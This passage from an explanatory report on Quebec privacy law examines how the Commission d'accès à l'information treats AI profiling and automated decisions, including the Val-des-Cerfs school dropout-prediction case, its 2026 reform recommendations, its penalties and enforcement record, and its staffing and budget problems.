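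The board had hired Raymond Chabot Grant Thornton, an advisory firm, to build the tool. Before giving the firm a copy of its pupil database, the board removed 80 data items it considered sensitive, including names, addresses and usernames. The tool cross-referenced more than 300 types of raw data. CTREQ's *L'intelligence artificielle au service de la persévérance scolaire* (2023), a presentation on the project, groups the variables into attendance, behaviour, performance, school profile and socio-demographic data. The tool produced a spreadsheet of file numbers, each with a level of risk and the factors behind it. It contained no names, but the board could match the numbers to pupils in its own database.

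The board argued that it had not collected any new personal information, because it was only making better use of data it already held. The Commission disagreed because the tool produced new information about identifiable pupils, which would form part of a profile and could affect decisions about them. In its view, producing that information amounted to collecting it.

A public body that collects personal information must be able to show that the information is necessary, and must tell people why it is collecting it, who will have access and what their rights are. The board replied that parents already heard every month about any difficulties at school. The Commission held that these monthly updates were no substitute for telling parents that an AI system was generating predictions about their child.

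The Commission accepted that the board could reuse the data without consent, because preventing dropout was compatible with the board's original reason for holding it, which was to help pupils succeed. It ordered the board to tell parents about the project, the use of their children's data and the new information the tool had created. It invited the board to destroy the spreadsheet and recommended an impact assessment before the tool went into use, but ordered neither.

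The decision predates the duties described above, which took effect for public bodies in September 2023, so the Commission relied on older provisions of the Access Act. A school body that started the same project today would have to conduct a privacy impact assessment. It is less clear that section 65.0.1 would require notice of profiling, because the tool used the board's own files and collected nothing directly from pupils. The parents' main protection was the Commission's finding that inferring personal information counts as collecting it.

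Even with that finding, the right to correct information works badly for predictions. A parent can show that the school recorded an absence by mistake, but it is much harder to show that a "high" risk level is wrong. Even if the pupil later graduates, that doesn't prove the risk level was wrong.

### What the Commission proposed in 2026

The Val-des-Cerfs finding is a single decision about a public body. In its five-year report, the Commission d'accès à l'information acknowledges that the statutes are not explicit enough about when inferences are personal information, and asks legislators to settle the point. Its proposals are not law, and Farmilo, in *Quebec's access and privacy watchdog seeks a sweeping overhaul*, doubts that the report will lead to quick action.

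Recommendation 33 would add inferences made by profiling to the definition of personal information. Recommendation 35 would treat creating or inferring personal information as collecting it, and recommendation 36 would extend the duties to inform accordingly. Together, these changes would help someone like Nadia the most. Her score would clearly be her personal information, so she could ask to see it even if an officer had made the decision, though she would still have no right to the officer's reasons. A credit agency could no longer avoid telling her about a score by arguing that it had collected nothing from her.

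Recommendation 34 is more ambitious and less precise. It would replace or supplement the test of whether information identifies someone, which could extend the law to profiles of people whom an organisation can single out but not name. Recommendation 37 would require a parent's or tutor's consent for algorithmic inferences about a child under 14, unless they are clearly for the child's benefit. Most grade 6 pupils are 11 or 12, so the rule would cover them, but a school would no doubt say that a dropout warning benefits them. That would be true if the warning led to extra tutoring, but not if it led teachers to expect less of them.

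The Commission has objected that procedural duties can burden harmless practices and let risky ones through, and it has to answer that objection for impact assessments too. Section 3.3 is open to both criticisms. A bakery must assess its cake-order software, although proportionality allows a shorter assessment. A lender can record a serious risk, file the assessment and launch the system anyway.

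Recommendations 50 and 51 respond to the first complaint. They would add conditions to the triggers, define the terms, and let the government list projects that always need an assessment and projects that never do. This would bring Quebec closer to the GDPR, which requires an assessment only when processing is likely to create a high risk. The change is sensible as long as the list of exempt projects doesn't grow to include systems that score or rank people.

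Recommendation 45 would add an algorithmic impact analysis for AI systems intended for automated decisions about people. It doesn't use the word "exclusively", so legislators could apply it to tools that only inform a human's decision. Recommendation 44 would extend every assessment to rights and freedoms beyond privacy and require measures to reduce the risks. A lender would then have good reason to check whether its form disadvantages single parents. But neither proposal would expressly require an organisation to abandon a project whose risks remain serious.

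Other proposals would make assessments easier to check. Recommendation 52 would make skipping a required assessment a specific breach, and recommendation 54 would oblige organisations to keep an internal register of the assessments they have done. Recommendation 53 would require public bodies to publish a summary in certain circumstances. Businesses would still not have to publish anything, so the proposals would not help an applicant refused by a lender find out what was in the lender's assessment.

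In recommendation 24, the Commission calls for a central register of public-sector algorithms and binding rules on what public bodies must publish about each AI system they use or plan to use. It suggests that these rules could go in the existing regulation on proactive publication, but that regulation covers only 7% of the public bodies subject to the Access Act. Most would therefore be exempt unless legislators also extended the regulation to all of them, as recommendation 18 proposes. The Commission's investigation of the tool at Val-des-Cerfs began with a newspaper article. If both recommendations were adopted, parents could look up a similar tool while a school body was still planning it.

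## Enforcement by the Commission

The Commission can impose heavy penalties on a business that doesn't tell applicants that software rejected them, but it imposed no penalties under any part of the law in the year to March 2026.

### Penalties, orders and damages

The Commission can open an inquiry on its own initiative or after a complaint, which can be anonymous. It can send inspectors and demand documents from anyone.

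The Commission's most direct sanction against a business is an administrative monetary penalty of up to $10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The Québec Official Publisher's *Protection of personal information in the private sector* lists two breaches of section 12.1 among the failures that can lead to a penalty: not informing someone about an exclusively automated decision, and not letting them submit observations. The first probably covers a refusal to explain the decision on request, because section 12.1 also uses the word "inform" for the explanation.

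The percentage raises the maximum penalty only for companies with a turnover above $500 million. Below that threshold, a small lender faces the same $10 million maximum as a larger one, but the Commission must consider the lender's ability to pay, the number of people affected and any compensation the lender has offered them, among other factors.

Suppose Nadia's lender sends out refusals without the required notice. Before imposing a penalty, a person designated by the Commission, who can't be a member of either of its divisions, must send the lender a notice of non-compliance and let it respond. The lender can ask a member of the oversight division to review any penalty, receive written reasons, and then go to the Court of Québec. Section 12.1 gives Nadia no such rights. The lender can also avoid a penalty by giving the Commission an undertaking to fix the problem and keeping to it, but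 neither a penalty nor an undertaking reverses the refusal Nadia received.

The Commission can impose a penalty only within two years of the failure. By November 2025, it could therefore no longer penalize a lender for omitting the notice from an October 2023 refusal. Each later refusal without a notice is presumably a new failure, so the Commission can still penalize a lender that continues to omit it.

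Penal fines, which require a prosecution, are higher. Mondaq's *Does the implementation of Law 25 present any challenges for your business* gives the maximum as $25 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, up from a few tens of thousands of dollars before the reform. These fines are harder to apply to section 12.1 because breaching it does not seem to be a specific offence. A prosecutor would probably have to argue that the business used personal information in contravention of the law.

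An order could help more people than a fine, for instance by making the lender add the notice to every refusal email. The Commission can order remedial measures after an inquiry into the "collection, retention or communication" of personal information. The English text omits use, which section 12.1 regulates, and a business might rely on that omission to resist an order. The Commission weakened that argument in the Val-des-Cerfs case, when it found that inferring information amounts to collecting it. A business that contests an order in court must usually obey it in the meantime.

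People can also sue. The Access Act (Éditeur officiel du Québec, *Accès aux documents des organismes publics*) requires courts to award punitive damages of at least $1,000 when a public body violates someone's privacy rights intentionally or through gross fault and causes them harm. The Private Sector Act has a similar rule. One person would rarely find $1,000 worth a lawsuit, but 5,000 rejected loan applicants suing together could claim $5 million if a court applied the minimum to each. They would still have to prove harm, which is difficult if the lender would have refused them anyway.

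The Access Act contains another remedy, much older than Law 25. A court can annul a public body's decision if the body based it on inaccurate personal information or used the information contrary to the Act. The body can defeat the claim by showing that it would have made the same decision with the correct information. Someone refused a grant because of a wrong income figure could use this remedy, but it probably wouldn't help someone whose only complaint is that the ministry didn't disclose that the decision was automated.

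| Measure | Business that breaches section 12.1 | Public body that breaches section 65.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative monetary penalty | Yes, up to $10 million or 2% of turnover | No |
| Penal fine | Uncertain; up to $25 million or 4% of turnover | Uncertain; the Access Act has its own, much lower fines |
| Order by the Commission | Probably | Probably |
| Punitive damages | At least $1,000, for harm caused intentionally or by gross fault | Same |
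| Annulment of the decision by a court | No equivalent in the Private Sector Act | Possible, mainly for inaccurate information |

### The Metro order

In early 2025 the Commission stopped the grocery chain Metro from launching a facial-recognition system as planned. The system would have compared shoppers' faces with those of people linked to earlier shoplifting or fraud. The Commission held that this amounted to confirming people's identity with biometric data, which requires their express consent. Metro did not plan to ask for consent, and shoplifters were unlikely to give it, so the system could not serve its purpose under the order.

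Quebec's biometrics rules, which are in a separate statute on information technology, require an organisation to tell the Commission about a biometric database at least 60 days before using it. The Commission can forbid the organisation from going ahead. Sections 12.1 and 65.2, which cover automated decisions, have no similar rule. A lender can start rejecting applicants automatically without telling the Commission, which may learn about it only if someone complains.

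### The record in 2025-2026

In its May 2026 budget document, the Commission d’accès à l’information (2026) told the National Assembly that it had imposed no administrative penalties or penal fines in 2025-2026 and had collected no penal fines in five years. Its answer on administrative penalties covers only 2025-2026, so it excludes the first 18 months in which the Commission could impose them and the period since March 2026.

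The Commission received 863 complaints in the eleven months to the end of February 2026. Its examples of their subjects include the collection, use and retention of personal information, but not automated decisions. The list isn't exhaustive, and staff could have counted a complaint about an automated refusal under "use".

The Commission listed ten investigations for the year, seven following complaints and three on its own initiative, including the joint TikTok investigation. None concerned an automated decision. Five ended with a letter reminding the organisation of its obligations, and only one led to an order. In that case, the Commission ordered Crane Supply, which had cameras in the cabs of its delivery trucks, either to keep only a few seconds of footage around an incident or to stop filming inside the trucks. The company also had to stop recording when the engine was off and destroy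 the excess footage, and it complied with the order.

The Commission had four people working full-time on investigations, in a province with 1,024,273 businesses. When legislators asked how many of these businesses had met their obligations under Law 25, the Commission gave only the total number of businesses. It also said that it has no data on whether public bodies comply with the new obligations as a whole.

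### Money, staff and the workplace crisis

In March 2021 the Commission asked for $62 million over five years and 118 permanent staff to apply the reform. It later reduced the request to $46 million and 79 staff because of the economic situation. The government granted $19.5 million, about 42% of the reduced amount, and 41 posts.

According to the five-year report of the Commission d'accès à l'information, its annual budget rose from $8.3 million in 2021-2022 to $12.2 million in 2026-2027, and its authorised posts rose from 73 to 92. The net gain of 19 posts is fewer than half of the 41 that the government approved. The 2026-2027 budget seems to be a cut of about 10%, since the budget document lists $13.5 million for the year before. Between 2021-2022 and 2025-2026, complaints rose by 414% and reports of data breaches by 478%.

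Besides having a limited budget, the Commission faced government spending restrictions that lowered the number of staff it could employ. As a result, it expected to end 2025-2026 with a surplus of $633,653, which it effectively could not use to hire more investigators.

The delays also affect people who take a dispute to the Commission's tribunal. If Nadia's lender refused to correct the entry for her old car loan, she could ask the tribunal to decide. In 2025-2026, cases that it decided without a postponement took an average of 433 days, or more than 14 months, so winning would do little for an applicant who needs a loan now.

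The Commission also has serious internal problems. *Une firme externe confirme l’ampleur de la crise à la Commission d’accès* (2026), a Radio-Canada story carried in Droit-inc, describes an assessment that the consulting firm PRDSA did at the request of Quebec's workplace health and safety regulator. It drew 81 participants, or 88% of the Commission's staff. Among the employees surveyed, 91% reported unconstructive behaviour by senior management, 85% didn't agree that the working climate was healthy, and 54% were thinking of leaving because of it. The Commission confirmed that for about a year nobody had been responsible for answering the phone, so staff took turns returning voicemails on top of their other work.

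According to Radio-Canada's sources, the president and the vice-president for oversight were themselves off work. The Commission wouldn't confirm this, but said the vice-president for the tribunal was the most senior person present. The Private Sector Act assigns investigations and orders to the president and the members of the oversight division. Another member of that division can act alone in many matters, so the absence of both wouldn't stop enforcement, but an ambitious first case on section 12.1 would be less likely.

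### Why has nobody paid a penalty?

Most businesses may comply with section 12.1, but the Commission's figures don't show this because it doesn't measure compliance. The rise in complaints doesn't suggest that organisations find privacy law easy to follow, although it could partly reflect greater awareness of new rights. Section 12.1 may also cover few decisions in practice, especially if businesses keep an employee involved in most of them.

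The Commission seems to prefer guidance to punishment. Since the reform, it has published guidelines on consent and 13 videos for businesses, and redesigned its website. In 2025-2026, 69 organisations declared biometric systems to it, and it contacted about 60 of them to explain the rules. The Private Sector Act encourages this approach by letting a business avoid a penalty by giving an undertaking. If a business corrects its practices when asked, or when ordered to, as Crane Supply did, a fine adds little for the people already affected, though it might deter other businesses.

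The Commission has four investigators, so it is hard to tell whether it favours guidance by choice or for lack of staff. It asked for almost twice as many new posts as it received, which suggests that it would have investigated more with more staff.

Breaches of the notice duty also tend to stay hidden. If Nadia's lender doesn't tell her that software refused her application, she will probably assume that an employee did and have no reason to complain. A regulator that relies on complaints will therefore hear less about businesses that ignore section 12.1 completely than about those that give notice but explain their decisions poorly. The Commission does little to make up for this through publicity. It listed $3,212 of spending on promoting access and privacy rights in 2025-2026.

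The Commission can act without waiting for complaints. It could require 20 online lenders to send it their standard refusal emails and a description of how they decide, which would show how many automate refusals without telling applicants. This would be much cheaper than 20 full investigations. Until someone does such a check, the lack of penalties is weak evidence that businesses comply, because undetected breaches combined with too few investigators explain it at least as well.

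### The Commission's proposals and the new government

Three recommendations in the five-year report concern the Commission's powers and resources. In Recommendation 71, the Commission asks for enough money and staff to carry out its mandate, without naming a figure. Recommendation 72 would move control of its budget and staffing from the government to the Office of the National Assembly, the legislature's administrative body. The Commission monitors ministries and rules on disputes involving them, so it has good reason not to want the government to set its budget. Neither change would by itself repair relations between management and staff. PRDSA's assessment also attributes the crisis to a transformation that management carried out quickly, centrally and with little explanation.

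Recommendation 74 would restrict administrative penalties to failures that the Commission can establish objectively, and add some that the Private Sector Act now leaves out. Skipping a required impact assessment would probably be one of the additions. A missing notice under section 12.1 would still qualify, because the Commission can check whether the lender sent one. Deciding whether an explanation identified the "principal" factors takes more judgement. A lender that told Nadia only that she "did not meet our lending criteria" might therefore escape a penalty, though the Commission could still try to order a better answer. The change would give a small team simpler cases, but might weaken the part of section 12.1 that is most useful to applicants. The recommendation doesn't propose extending these penalties to public bodies.

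The report reached the National Assembly less than four months before the election of 5 October 2026. Farmilo expected the vote to delay any study of it until a new government took office. That government was in place by late November, according to *Les mandats secrets des ministres québécois* (Grenier, 2026), a commentary on a municipal affairs website. Grenier's organisation had requested letters in which the premier sets out ministers' mandates, as one way to learn the new government's priorities, but the government refused to release them.

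On 30 November the Commission again drew attention to recommendation 73, which would end appeals from its tribunal to the Court of Québec and leave only judicial review by the Superior Court. Two days later, Vernier (2026) wrote in *La CAI veut supprimer l’appel à la Cour du Québec* that the next step was up to the government and the National Assembly.

The statutes give the committee that studies the report until 11 June 2027, a year after the report was tabled, to consider whether they should be amended. The government does not have to propose a bill afterwards. The Commission's 2016 report called for a substantial rewrite of the rules on access to government documents, which still hasn't happened. The Assembly did, however, reform the privacy rules in 2021 by passing Law 25.
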